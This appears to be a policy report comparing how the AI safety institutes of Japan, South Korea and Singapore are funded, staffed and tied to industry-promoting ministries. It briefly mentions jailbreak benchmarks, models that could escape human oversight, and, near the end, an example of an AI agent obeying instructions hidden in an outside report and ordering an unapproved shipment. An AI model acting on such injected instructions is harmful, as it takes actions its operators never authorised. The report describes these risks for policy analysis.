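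The Cabinet Office was also arguing for a bigger institute when it wrote this, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses. But METI, the institute's other funder, also wrote in its January plan that J-AISI's staff and budget had been weak since its founding. Since both funders admit the shortage, it is well documented. Neither blames METI's chip programmes for it. They compare J-AISI with institutes abroad. The British one has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the American one has $10 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

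### A ratio, and what is wrong with it

According to METI, the draft regular budget for fiscal 2026 gives 1.239 trillion yen to AI and chips. The 8.8 billion yen for strengthening J-AISI equals 0.71% of that amount, or about one yen for every 141 yen of promotion, which is one way to compare the ministry's priorities.

Both numbers are right, but they belong to different budgets. The 8.8 billion yen is in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, and the 1.239 trillion yen is in the regular budget for fiscal 2026, when METI's chip and AI money almost quadrupled from 332.8 billion yen. The 8.8 billion yen would be 2.6% of that smaller fiscal 2025 figure. It would be 0.6% of the chip and AI money in the fiscal 2026 budget and the preceding supplementary budget combined, which is about 1.5 trillion yen according to a Finance Ministry budget examiner's paper.

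The two sums also serve different purposes. Much of the larger one goes to research on next-generation chips and to training models on expensive hardware. An organisation of 31 people that writes guidelines and runs tests couldn't sensibly spend a tenth of that. The sums came from separate decisions, with the J-AISI money drawn from the Cabinet Office's budget and the rest from METI's. The percentage would therefore be low even if every official involved cared a great deal about safety.

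Comparing money within a single supplementary budget removes some of these faults.

| J-AISI money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 billion yen, fiscal 2025 supplementary | 153.7 billion yen, METI's programme for communications systems and chip technology, same budget | 5.7% |
| 8.8 billion yen, fiscal 2025 supplementary | 438 billion yen, all ministries' AI measures, same budget | 2.0% |
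| 380 million yen, fiscal 2024 supplementary | 165.3 billion yen, all ministries' AI measures, same budget | 0.2% |

The figure for METI's programme comes from METI. The figures for all ministries come from the Cabinet Office's summary, which leaves out schemes where the Office couldn't separate the AI component. The rows for all ministries are the most informative. Between the two years, total AI spending in the supplementary budgets grew 2.6-fold and the amount for J-AISI grew 23-fold, so J-AISI's share rose almost ninefold. These shares still count the AIST commission as J-AISI money, and they start from a very low base. Even so, they don't fit the idea that a safety institute loses ground as promotion grows.

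### The fiscal 2027 request

Takaichi's government wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets, which could matter a good deal to J-AISI. Uddin (2026), in *Japanese government to seek record $819B in budget requests*, reported that ministries had no spending ceiling for projects linked to the growth strategy in their fiscal 2027 requests. The government also plans to budget for multiyear policies from the start, without assuming that a supplementary budget will top them up.

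METI's request was 7.73 trillion yen, about two and a half times the previous one, because it now includes items that the ministry would normally save for a supplementary budget. According to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*, 4.53 trillion yen of this is in the new category without a ceiling, including 1.43 trillion yen for AI in robots, chip production and other purposes. Jiji gives no amount for J-AISI.

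In July, the cabinet revised its AI policy and called for J-AISI to become significantly stronger with help from foreign agencies and AI developers. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* linked the revision to the dangers of the newest models. The Finance Ministry still had to decide how much to spend on this. *Japan seeks record $56B defense budget amid military buildup* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that requests in the new category came to more than 10 trillion yen across government, and that the ministry was to review them before the cabinet approved a draft budget by the end of 2026. If J-AISI gets its own line in that draft, it will have regular money for a larger staff for the first time. If it doesn't, nothing comparable will replace the schedules in METI's January plans when they end in March 2027.

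On 6 November the government took about 10 billion yen from its reserve for a one-off emergency package on cyberattacks, but none of it was reported as set aside for J-AISI. Mynavi News' *政府、AIによる脆弱性チェックに20.4億円 サイバー攻撃対策を強化* (2026) lists 2.04 billion yen to look for weaknesses in government systems with advanced AI, 3.8 billion for systems under the Digital Agency, and about 4.1 billion for police equipment and related work. These add up to about 9.94 billion yen, nearly the whole package. The Cabinet Office's April paper gives J-AISI a part in dealing with AI-driven cyberattacks, so the package was an obvious chance to fund that work. Government bodies may still ask J-AISI to help with the checks.

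### South Korea

South Korea's fiscal year is the calendar year. MSIT requests the institute's money as part of its own budget request, and the institute receives it through ETRI. The budget ministry drafts the government's budget, which goes to the National Assembly in early September, and the Assembly is supposed to vote by 2 December. Before the budget ministry decides, an MSIT office proposes how to divide the main research budget among all the ministries. MSIT is therefore both an applicant for research money and the first reviewer of applications, which should make it easier for MSIT to protect a small unit if it wants to.

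Kim Myung-joo discussed the 2026 increase in an October 2025 interview. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the institute would use "sharply increased funding" to expand its testing capacity and work more closely with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The published summary gives no amount.

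A year later, the capacity of South Korea's institute still looked limited. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (28 September 2026) reported that six people at the institute do technical evaluation, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. It added that the institute's budget and computing power are far below those of Britain, the United States and Japan.

Comparing the British institute's 200 people with the Korean institute's six is probably too harsh on the Korean institute. Japan's Cabinet Office also puts the British institute at about 200 people, but describes only 90 of them as specialists. The 200 therefore seems to be the whole British staff, while the six are only part of the Korean one. MSIT planned for about 30 people in all, which could include the six evaluators. Six is still very few for the range of testing the institute has taken on.

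Edaily's remark on budgets allows a rough upper limit on the Korean institute's funding. If Edaily was comparing it with the American institute's 10 million dollars a year, the Korean institute receives well under 15 billion won, which is less than 0.15% of the 9.9 trillion won that MLex gave for the country's 2026 AI budget. This estimate depends on a guess about which American figure Edaily used. The percentage also has the same weakness as the Japanese ratio, since most of the AI budget has nothing to do with evaluation.

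According to Money Today (2026), the South Korean government plans to raise spending on AI-related research again in 2027, by 69.1% to 4.1 trillion won, while research spending as a whole rises by 11.1%. AI has the largest share among the ten strategic technologies the government singled out, and its budget leaves room for a safety institute many times the present size. Whether MSIT uses the money for this will be clear from the number of evaluators before it is clear from any policy statement.

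### Singapore

The S$50 million grant fixed the Digital Trust Centre's funding in advance for five years from 1 October 2022, at an average of S$10 million a year. Singapore's safety institute therefore doesn't compete for money each year, as the Japanese and Korean institutes do.

The money was for digital trust in general. Josephine Teo announced the centre on 1 June 2022. The Economic Development Board's website reported that the centre would work on trusted data sharing, digital identity and algorithms for evaluating whether a system is trustworthy. IMDA expected it to train at least 100 people. The plan also included testing AI products, under the heading of accreditation. The later safety role built on that, but the founders didn't set aside a sum for the testing.

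On its "About Us" page, the Singapore AI Safety Institute still says that this one grant of S$50 million pays for the centre's work, which it now describes as including AI safety, and doesn't mention any addition in 2024. The same money has to cover research grants for other universities, grants for companies that develop new products, engineering help for firms, test environments and training. How much goes to examining AI models is unclear. IMDA's own staff are on a separate payroll, so Singapore's safety work costs more than the centre's share of the grant.

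The five-year grant ends in the autumn of 2027. By then, IMDA and the National Research Foundation will have to decide whether to renew it and whether to give AI safety its own allocation. Having two funders gives the centre some protection, because the foundation has less stake than IMDA in how quickly companies adopt AI.

### Four ways a host could hold the budget down

The simplest explanation is competition inside the ministry's budget request. Officials defending chips, AI models and a safety institute in the same negotiation may give up the smallest item first. The Japanese evidence for this is weak. METI did not have to trade the 8.8 billion yen against Rapidus, because the money was in the Cabinet Office's budget. There J-AISI competed with banks, shipyards and self-driving systems, and if all of its money came from the shared pool of 34.1 billion yen, it took about a quarter. Competition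 inside METI could still explain why J-AISI has had so little regular money, but showing that would require seeing IPA's request to METI and METI's request to the Finance Ministry. In South Korea the institute's funding rose in the same year that the AI budget nearly tripled, which suggests that more promotion money can also raise safety funding. In Singapore, AI testing competes with the centre's other duties for money from the same grant.

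The Japanese record is much clearer on one-off money. Both of the large sums that J-AISI has received came from supplementary budgets, and it has to spend them on staff who will still need paying after the money is gone. That kind of funding suits officials on loan for one or two years, but not permanent specialists. Japan funds many other things this way, including chips, so the practice isn't specific to AI safety. However, part of the money for METI's communications and chip technology programme, in the same supplementary budget, goes into a fund at NEDO, and Japanese ministries use such funds to spend money over several years, whereas the plans for J-AISI run for 15 months.

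Tying J-AISI's funding to industrial results has affected what it does more than how much it gets. METI argued that the January grant would raise private investment in AI, and the grant went ahead. Its effect on the work shows in the targets, which are all things companies can use: guides, test data, a tool and a certification scheme. None of them requires J-AISI to find a fault in a particular model. The Cabinet Office's wider list does include preparations for evaluating frontier models, but these are studies, whereas the guidelines and tools have deadlines. An institute under a security ministry might have got less money and spent more of it on attacking models, though this is a guess.

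J-AISI itself complains that pay rules make recruiting harder. Japan's governing party has asked the government to let the institute pay more than civil-service salaries, in a proposal that also covers its funding. The problem also arises outside ministries that promote industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing that the American institute struggles to recruit testers who could earn more in private companies. The Singapore institute may find recruiting easier, since its researchers work for a university.

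J-AISI's pay rules and one-off funding both encourage it to buy work from outside, because it has billions of yen to use within 15 months and can't offer specialists a competitive salary or a long contract. This is an inference, but it matches both the Cabinet Office's findings on J-AISI's output before the money arrived and the route of the January grant, which ends with private contractors. Spending more money this way would give Japan more tools and data sets without adding many people to J-AISI who know how to make them.

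## How free are the institutes from the ministries that promote AI?

None of the three institutes is legally separate from its host, and none is publicly known to have reported a poor safety result for a company from its own country. This absence is hard to interpret. In the spring of 2026, J-AISI could not yet test companies' models by itself, so it had little to publish. The South Korean institute had tested a number of models but kept the results private for a year and a half, with one known exception that was favorable to a Korean company. The Singapore institute's public work mostly covers testing methods.

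### What the law settles

Ministries created J-AISI by joint decision and can reshape or close it the same way, but Japanese law sets which ministries supervise its host, IPA. Adding a supervisor to balance METI therefore takes an act of parliament. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office noted that it could become a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, as the governing party had asked, only after a change in the law.

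The Cabinet Office also calls J-AISI a "public third-party body" that examines AI from a specialist and neutral position. J-AISI is independent of a company that submits a chatbot for testing, but not of METI, which oversees its host and, through GENIAC, pays part of the cost of training many Japanese models. The description therefore fits a test of an American model better than a test of one that GENIAC subsidised.

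In South Korea's AI Basic Act, the article on the safety institute appears alongside those on the presidential council and the AI Policy Center. The next chapter, the longest in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list, covers the AI industry, including start-ups, data centres and expansion abroad. MSIT is responsible for the whole Act and drafted the decree that fills in its details. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*, the November 2025 draft covered how the government designates the institute and how the institute operates. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates the final decree to January 2026 and an amendment, which followed changes to the Act, to July. Because the rules on designating the institute are in a decree, the government can change them without a vote in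 the National Assembly.

Singapore's institute is a title that the government gave to a university centre. If the government withdrew the title, NTU's researchers would still have the centre and their other work, so they depend on it less than the staff of a unit that exists only for AI safety would. The government would also lose little by withdrawing it. According to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, the centre is to provide "science-based input to our work in AI governance". IMDA is therefore an intended user of the centre's findings as well as one of its two funders.

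### Who picks and employs the people

MSIT announced Kim Myung-joo's appointment on 12 November 2024, two weeks before the South Korean institute opened. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* describes him as a professor of information security who had led an association and a policy forum on AI ethics, so he came from neither the ministry nor a company. His three-year term ends on 11 November 2027. A fixed term helps a director who annoys the ministry, because removing him early would call for an explanation, but it also lets the government choose a more accommodating successor in a year's time without dismissing anyone.

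The Korea AI Safety Institute gets its staff through ETRI. When the institute opened, The Asia Business Daily reported that ETRI had lent it eight people and that the number would rise to 18 by January 2025. The newspaper saw limitations in the link to ETRI, mainly that the institute had too few staff for its work. The institute's *AISI Career* refers applicants to ETRI's recruitment site.

ETRI also builds AI models. In a December issue of its webzine, it presented Safe LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, and claimed that it was ten times safer than global standards. ETRI released its own benchmark, HoliSafe, at the same time. If the safety institute checked the claim, its staff would be evaluating a model built by other ETRI employees.

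Akiko Murakami, director of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), doesn't depend on METI for her next job, but her other employer, the insurer Sompo, has a stake in some of J-AISI's work. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to build benchmarks for particular industries, including finance, Sompo's sector. In March 2026, according to its annual report, J-AISI published two manuals for chief AI officers, the executives who oversee a company's use of AI. Murakami holds a related post at Sompo, as chief data officer. The manuals are voluntary, so Sompo gains or loses little from them. A finance benchmark that counted towards a certificate would create a more serious conflict of interest, and J-AISI would then need a clear rule on when its director steps aside. J-AISI's July 2026 slides list both her posts but give no term of office.

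One of her deputies, Satoshi Sekine, held research posts at both the National Institute of Informatics and RIKEN in November 2025. His slides from that month are about teaching LLM-jp, a Japanese language model, to refuse dangerous requests. His working group wrote 1,800 questions and example answers by hand for this training and published them. He is helping to make one Japanese model safer while he helps run the body that may one day test Japanese models. J-AISI could hardly staff itself without people like him, because the field has so few specialists. His employers are public research bodies, which have less to lose from a bad score than a company does.

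The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials, who would bring in other interests. The governing party had proposed that every ministry send someone, and that those concerned with digital policy send several. If that happens, METI's influence within J-AISI will fall, because the newcomers will return to a dozen employers. J-AISI will also become more closely tied to the government as a whole. Three of the 13 are to help run the organisation, which would give them a large say in a body this small.

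In Singapore the researchers work at NTU, which protects them from direct orders better than a ministry post would, but they still need grants, including IMDA's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's "About Us" page describes the two partner organisations but names no director, so it doesn't show who would decide if IMDA and the researchers disagreed.

### What J-AISI examines

According to its annual report, J-AISI carries out investigations, studies standards and develops evaluation methods based on policies and directives from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. J-AISI and METI, its supervising ministry, also jointly run the study group that updates the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which METI and the internal affairs ministry issue. Version 1.2 came out in March 2026.

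The report's list of work for fiscal 2025 includes guides to data quality and to handling AI incidents, surveys, international joint tests, and the evaluation tool that companies can run on their own products. The list includes no evaluation of a named company's model, which fits the Cabinet Office's judgement that J-AISI could not yet evaluate models itself. In May 2026, Murakami's slides still described J-AISI as working towards this ability. She cited Anthropic's decision to hold back a model, Mythos, because of its cyberattack capabilities, and noted that the British institute had already examined various models.

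Companies have a good deal of influence on how J-AISI's tests develop. SB Intuitions and NTT, which both build language models, belong to the task force on the evaluation tool. J-AISI's April 2026 summary of the task force's work describes two dangers: careless AI that harms users and society, and safe AI so inconvenient that users leave and costs rise until the business fails. J-AISI wants evaluation to balance the two. It is sensible to consult developers, since they know their products, but the task force also treats lost sales as a drawback of strict testing, a concern that a body focused only on harm would leave to the companies.

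JAI-Trust, a Japanese project to build benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI, had not decided by May 2026 where to publish results or how much to reveal. The project's slides give a technical reason for caution: developers who can see the questions and marking criteria can train their models to pass. The group therefore wanted to hide both from anyone who submits a model, and to withhold the marks for individual answers. This protects the test, but the public must then trust whoever runs the platform.

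The Cabinet Office's plans would also let companies decide whether J-AISI examines them. It wants J-AISI to check whether people could misuse frontier models, beginning with new products from firms that have signed a memorandum of cooperation. A firm that expects a bad result could decline to sign. The work would later extend from language models to agents and robots. The governing party went further in December 2025 and proposed that developers worldwide commission J-AISI to evaluate their models before release. That would give J-AISI access to unreleased models and also make the companies its clients.

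### What the South Korean institute has published

The South Korean institute has some protection from ministry influence in how it chooses subjects. According to its *AI Safety Assessment*, it starts from risks under discussion internationally, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or that could escape human oversight. MSIT would find it awkward to remove such subjects. MSIT could more easily influence which models the institute tests and what happens to the results.

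On 29 December 2025 MSIT published what it called the country's first safety evaluation of a Korean model, and named Kakao as the developer. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the model, Kanana Essence 1.5, scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, both from 2024. The test appears to be the one that Kakao and the institute carried out together that year.

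Six months later ZDNet Korea reported that the institute had kept its evaluation results private since its launch in November 2024 and would now release them step by step. The results cover major Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones, and the institute presented the change as a move towards transparency. The two reports suggest that the only result made public in those 19 months was favourable, and that the ministry announced it. The plan to publish more may correct this, and it counts in favour of the institute's independence that the plan came from the institute itself.

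An agreement with Kakao on 28 September 2026, by contrast, gives the company a say in what the institute publishes about its models, in return for access to them before release. Kakao will supply its models and agents, along with the infrastructure for testing them, and the institute will do the testing and improve the methods. They will begin with language models, before and after release, then move on to multimodal models and agents, and finally build evaluation tools together. According to Newspim, a South Korean news agency, the two sides will review the results jointly and discuss how much to publish.

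Kakao also publishes its own safety scores. Edaily reported in August 2026 that the company had ranked two of its small models above Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on AssurAI, a Korean-language benchmark that Kakao had helped develop in a science ministry project. In Edaily's account, the safety institute had no part in the ranking, but readers could easily confuse Kakao's scores with the institute's. An independent institute would be useful because it could test the same models with questions that Kakao had not helped write.

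The state-backed foundation model is the most direct test of the institute's position, since MSIT pays for the project and oversees the institute that evaluated its safety. When the ministry announced the first round of results on 15 January 2026, it eliminated two of the five teams, one more than planned. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* reports that NC AI did poorly on performance and usability. Naver Cloud passed the technical check, but part of its model came directly from the Chinese company Alibaba, which defeated the purpose of a home-grown model. LG AI Research scored highest in all three parts of the assessment, with 33.6 points out of 40 on benchmarks, 31.6 out of 35 from experts and 25 from users.

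KBS World lists no safety score among the three parts. Safety may have counted toward the experts' marks, or teams may have had to pass a separate safety check. Either way, MSIT will embarrass a large Korean company in public when a project requires it, as it did by announcing that Naver Cloud had fallen short on independence from foreign technology. It has made no comparable statement about any team's safety, perhaps because all five did well or because it preferred not to.

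### Singapore's tests of testing

The Singapore institute's published exercises mostly test whether a method works. They use models to do this but aren't meant to rank them. None of the exercises on the institute's "About Us" page is a verdict on a Singaporean product or concerns MERaLiON, the language model that IMDA backs.

MERaLiON would be a natural subject for the institute to test. It works in languages the institute specialises in, and its ability to recognise emotion is relevant to the institute's existing research on users' emotional dependence on AI. Testing it would show whether the researchers at NTU feel free to criticise something their lead agency is promoting.

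### Why no bad result has come out

Nobody has shown that a ministry suppressed a poor result in any of the three countries, and there are several innocent explanations for why none has been published. In Japan, the best explanation is that J-AISI lacked the people and equipment to produce one. In South Korea, where testing did take place, companies may have handed over their models on condition that faults stayed private until they had repaired them, as is usual with security flaws in software. Evaluators may also have withheld details so that developers couldn't train on the test questions, or the Korean models may have done well. But officials may also have preferred to publish good scores, or the institute's staff may have guessed what their ministry would like and never suggested publishing poor ones.

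The record so far doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the institute would have published a good score for Kakao under any of them. A list of every model the institute has tested would help a great deal. Outsiders could compare the number of published and unpublished results, and the list would not reveal any model's weaknesses. A low score for a named Korean company would be stronger evidence of independence, and the institute's June 2026 promise gives it an opportunity to publish one.

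### Agreements with companies

The institutes and their lead agencies have signed agreements with several of the companies whose models they might test.

| Date | Parties | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2024 | South Korean institute and 24 companies, universities and research bodies | Work together on policy research, evaluation and development in AI safety |
| 29 October 2025 | J-AISI and Anthropic | Share information on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, exchange views on trends |
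| 12 June 2026 | IMDA and Microsoft | Research safety and security together, share information, develop a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models |
| 17 June 2026 | South Korean institute and OpenAI | Cooperate more closely on safety in high-risk areas |
| 28 September 2026 | South Korean institute and Kakao | Test Kakao's models and agents, then build evaluation tools |

J-AISI signed its memorandum with Anthropic on the day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. The minister for AI strategy attended the meeting, and Murakami was there because of the memorandum. According to the Cabinet Office, Takaichi thanked Anthropic for cooperating with J-AISI on safety and for helping with the government's use of AI and with start-ups. She also said she hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan.

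Nothing suggests that J-AISI made concessions in exchange for investment. The main items in the memorandum are modest and don't include testing models before release. But if J-AISI ever published a damaging result about Anthropic, it would be criticising a company that the Prime Minister had personally courted. Any resulting pressure wouldn't have to come through METI, and moving J-AISI to another host wouldn't remove it, because METI's chip and AI programmes are only one source of the government's interest in good relations with AI companies.

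The Korean consortium was formed the day the institute opened. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* lists the consortium's planned work as developing and testing safety frameworks, policy research that includes responses to international rules, and technical cooperation. The chief technology officer of the telecoms company KT and heads of university AI centres attended the opening. Kim told reporters that each member had presented what it could contribute, and that they would share solutions so that safety rules didn't become obstacles. Members that sell AI therefore help design the framework for judging it. University members can balance them, though they may also depend on MSIT for grants.

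J-AISI has a similar working group on health care, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking products against a standard). Most of its more than 30 participating organisations are private companies. In slides from July 2026, J-AISI argues that society will accept AI more readily if experts from each industry present the guidelines and evaluation results themselves. Some of those experts will work for the companies that sell the products.

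IMDA's agreement with Microsoft is mainly about access. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) links it to worldwide concern over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find unknown weaknesses in software and build attacks on them. Singapore wanted a way to examine such models. In their joint statement (Malay Mail, 2026), the two sides spoke of a trusted ecosystem that fosters innovation and keeps AI safe. TechNode Global adds that they will research agents together and develop evaluation methods and tools. They also plan to test how safely models work in different languages, in which the NTU researchers already have experience.

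Microsoft has other business with the Singapore government. It belongs to the MERaLiON Consortium, and in April it signed a separate memorandum with A*STAR on AI for manufacturing (A*STAR, 2026). A small country will find it hard to keep a company of that size in a single role. But IMDA leads on both the safety agreement and MERaLiON, so the same agency would have to deal with Microsoft as a partner in promotion and as a supplier of models for testing.

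### How much is there to capture?

The institutes' ties to these ministries matter less if the institutes control nothing that companies need. Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Industries try to capture regulators that control something they need, such as a licence, a permitted price or the right to sell. J-AISI, the South Korean institute and the NTU centre control none of these. Kim said at the opening that his institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". A ministry that wants to protect a company can ignore the testers' advice instead of pressuring them to change it.

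An institute with no powers also has reason to stay close to ministries and companies, because it can't demand a model and has to ask for it. Companies have more reason to agree if a ministry they deal with every day backs the request. If the institute frightened them off, it would have only public models to examine. J-AISI also argues in its annual report that an institute inside government can promote safety policy directly, whereas separate structures are harder to coordinate. METI's network has already given J-AISI access to national laboratories and to working trials with robots. An independent watchdog might have to build such contacts from nothing, and ministries could ignore its reports.

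The institutes have been slow to get the access to models they were promised. Kim's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, and ZDNet Korea reported that it was meant to check the safety of the most advanced models. In his November 2026 interview with the same site, Kim still listed access to models among the tasks ahead. Seven months after J-AISI signed with Anthropic, Murakami still described the ability to evaluate models as a goal. IMDA and Microsoft have agreed to look for ways of getting access. The clearest success is with Kakao, which is handing over its own models before release, but Kim's institute had to accept talks about publication.

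An industry can also benefit from influencing an institute that only gives advice. It has less to gain than from influencing a licensing authority, but it also has to spend much less. Customers may choose a product because a government body has tested it, and the December 2025 announcement gave Kakao a comparison with two foreign competitors that it could quote. Companies on the task forces can influence the test questions and pass marks, which other countries may later copy through joint tests and international standards. Officials can get much of what they want from an institute by deciding which results to announce, without changing any scores.

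The institutes may not remain purely advisory. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, J-AISI is to help design a certification scheme for AI, which the government would put into operation by fiscal 2028. J-AISI is also to give technical support to investigations under Article 16 of the AI Act, into issues such as deepfakes, copyright and discrimination in hiring, and to supply information that helps keep high-risk products off the market. South Korea's AI Basic Act already includes safety duties for companies, support for certification and administrative fines. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the government will wait at least a year before imposing the fines. If officials then use the institute's tests to decide who has broken the rules, its findings will be worth a lot of money to those companies. In Singapore,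 IMDA already has regulatory powers and can use what the NTU researchers find.

The argument that there is little to capture applies better to J-AISI as it was in 2024 than to the body planned for 2028. Certification would give companies a strong reason to influence J-AISI's tests, and METI, which promotes many of those companies, would still supervise J-AISI's host unless parliament changed the law.

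## How does each institute describe its purpose?

All three governments present AI safety as a way to help people and companies use AI. Japan's wording has changed the most. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office proposed that J-AISI should make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. In the same paper it planned tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The head of the South Korean institute promised on its opening day to help Korean companies abroad, but his staff have since tested models for dangerous abilities. Singapore kept the commercial aims of the university centre it chose as its institute and added a scientific one.

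Officials write statements of purpose partly to win budgets and recruits, so what each institute has produced is better evidence of its priorities.

### Japan's remit in 2024 and its purpose in 2026

J-AISI started with a technical remit, which Japan's Cabinet Office sums up as three jobs: surveys and draft standards for evaluating safety, methods for carrying out evaluations, and cooperation with foreign counterparts such as the British and American institutes. METI's January 2026 grant plan describes the same early work in more detail, adding subjects such as technology against disinformation and the links between AI and cybersecurity. Neither list includes investment, competitiveness or wider use of AI.

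The Japanese government named the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) the central institution for AI safety in its Integrated Innovation Strategy for 2024, an annual plan for science and technology. According to J-AISI's slides, the strategy put AI competitiveness and safety under a single heading, with faster innovation as the first item. J-AISI was therefore part of a growth policy from its first year, even though its own duties were technical.

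J-AISI later described itself in terms closer to that policy. In its recruiting guide of December 2025, it said it aims for innovation and transformation across society by achieving AI safety. In its annual report of March 2026, it wrote that it would "both address risks and drive innovation in the use of AI". The three roles it listed there were still close to the 2024 remit: research and standards for the government, a hub for Japanese work on safety, and consensus with institutes abroad. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について*, from the same month, its director, Murakami (2026), asked ministries to propose industry working groups for their own sectors, as places for "creating innovation through AI safety".

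The Cabinet Office went further in its paper of 7 April 2026, which it marked as a draft. J-AISI is to have the information and technology needed to provide "trustworthy AI", and so make Japan "the easiest country in the world" for developing and using AI. Japan's Cabinet Office put three missions under this purpose:

- as a hub for information on AI safety, to spread good, trustworthy products and services that use AI, and so improve people's lives and help solve social problems;
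- to speed up innovation and make Japan more competitive in AI, through international standards and similar work;
- to deter events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property from the development and spread of AI, by gathering and sharing information early and acting on it.

The first two missions concern the spread of AI and the strength of Japanese industry, although the first covers only trustworthy products. Only the third is mainly about preventing harm.

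The phrase about the easiest country came from the cabinet rather than METI. It is the slogan of the basic AI plan that the cabinet adopted in December 2025, and the Cabinet Office applied it to J-AISI. In her May 2026 slides, Murakami gives the purpose of the AI Act behind that plan as better lives for the public and economic development. An institute hosted by a different ministry would therefore probably have received the same promotional framing.

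Murakami repeated the new purpose in those slides but worded the missions more modestly, saying J-AISI was considering how to contribute to them, and to the second and third only from the technical side. She added that J-AISI would rely on soft law, meaning voluntary rules, to "remove barriers" to the introduction of AI, while helping businesses create value and use AI responsibly.

Six weeks later, the purpose was missing from J-AISI's general introduction to its work, a set of slides dated 1 July. The slides and their Japanese version both describe J-AISI's role as supporting public and private efforts to promote the safe and secure use of AI. It is more likely that staff updated an old set of slides than that J-AISI had second thoughts, because the Japanese version still has a note dating its list of member ministries to April 2025.

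### What METI wants from the January grant

METI was blunter about its aims in the terms of J-AISI's January 2026 grant, which is intended to "raise the amount of private investment in AI". The ministry argues that AI agents and robots are spreading quickly, and that Japan isn't ready to respond when one of them causes an incident that is hard to explain. It says this could put companies off using or developing such systems. METI expects companies to feel safe enough to invest if J-AISI supplies guides, tools and tests.

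Private investment in AI in Japan was 0.93 billion dollars in 2024, compared with 109 billion in the United States, according to slides that Japan's Cabinet Office presented to J-AISI's industry working group in March 2026.

METI set these targets in the grant plan:

| Strand | What J-AISI must deliver |
|---|---|
| AI agents | One guide to developing and using AI systems |
| | One tool for evaluating risks peculiar to the newest systems |
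| Benchmarks | Three published data sets for training and evaluation |
| | One published program to check that the evaluation is valid |
| | A scheme for certifying AI systems, based on classes of risk and evaluation guidelines |

None of the targets measures investment, so METI can't use them to tell whether the grant has achieved its stated aim. J-AISI could meet every target on time without any company investing more or any product becoming safer.

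METI wants the benchmarks to cover eight categories. One is general safety, which includes bias, false information and leaks. The others are particular fields (such as health care and law), jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), security, agents, models that handle several kinds of data, robots, and the platform for running the tests. None specifically covers weapons or systems that escape human control, though tests of jailbreaks and security could reveal some forms of serious misuse.

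### What J-AISI has produced

J-AISI's annual report for fiscal 2025 has 20 numbered entries in its main account of the institute's work. Sorted by type, they look like this:

| Type | Entries | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Guides and manuals | 7 | Evaluation, red teaming, incidents, data quality, chief AI officers, the *AI Guidelines for Business*, an introductory leaflet |
| Tools and benchmarks | 3 | The evaluation tool, its company task force, the benchmark project |
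| Surveys and maps | 3 | Known attacks on AI systems, effects on society, a map of safety activities |
| Standards and certification | 2 | International standards committees, research on certification |
| Events and agreements | 2 | A forum in Hiroshima, the memorandum with Anthropic |
| Testing with others | 2 | Joint tests with foreign institutes, a red-teaming challenge in Singapore |
| Trials with industry | 1 | The working group on health care, robots and other subjects |

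This count gives a leaflet the same weight as an international testing exercise, and someone else might classify a few entries differently. Still, guides are by far the largest group, and J-AISI worked with foreign partners on both testing entries.

Some of this work has commercial aims. J-AISI's manuals for chief AI officers are meant to help companies balance "maximizing ROI" (return on investment) with reducing risk and complying with rules. A committee of experts on certification worked "with the goal of formulating a winning scenario for Japan". In the report, J-AISI also defends its broad scope, arguing that users find its work easier to understand and adopt when it covers the use of AI as well as safety in depth.

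Other J-AISI work would look much the same at an institute with no interest in growth. J-AISI has published a survey of attacks on AI systems, and in May Murakami presented 11 types of attack, from planting false training data to hiding instructions in text a model will read. In another survey, J-AISI widened its focus from harm to users to include harm to society.

None of the 20 entries in J-AISI's report mentions weapons or an AI system that people can no longer control. The report defines AI safety as a human-centred state with safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, which reduces physical, psychological and economic risks to society. This definition is broad enough to include disasters, but J-AISI mostly applies it to ordinary products.

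Murakami gave two examples of this in March 2026. In one, an AI agent that plans a company's production reads an outside report in which someone has hidden instructions, and it orders a shipment that nobody approved. In the other, a care robot has to choose a route without escalators when guiding a person in a wheelchair, but should take a child by the hand and use the escalator. A failure in either case could do real damage, and any buyer would want the manufacturer to fix it.

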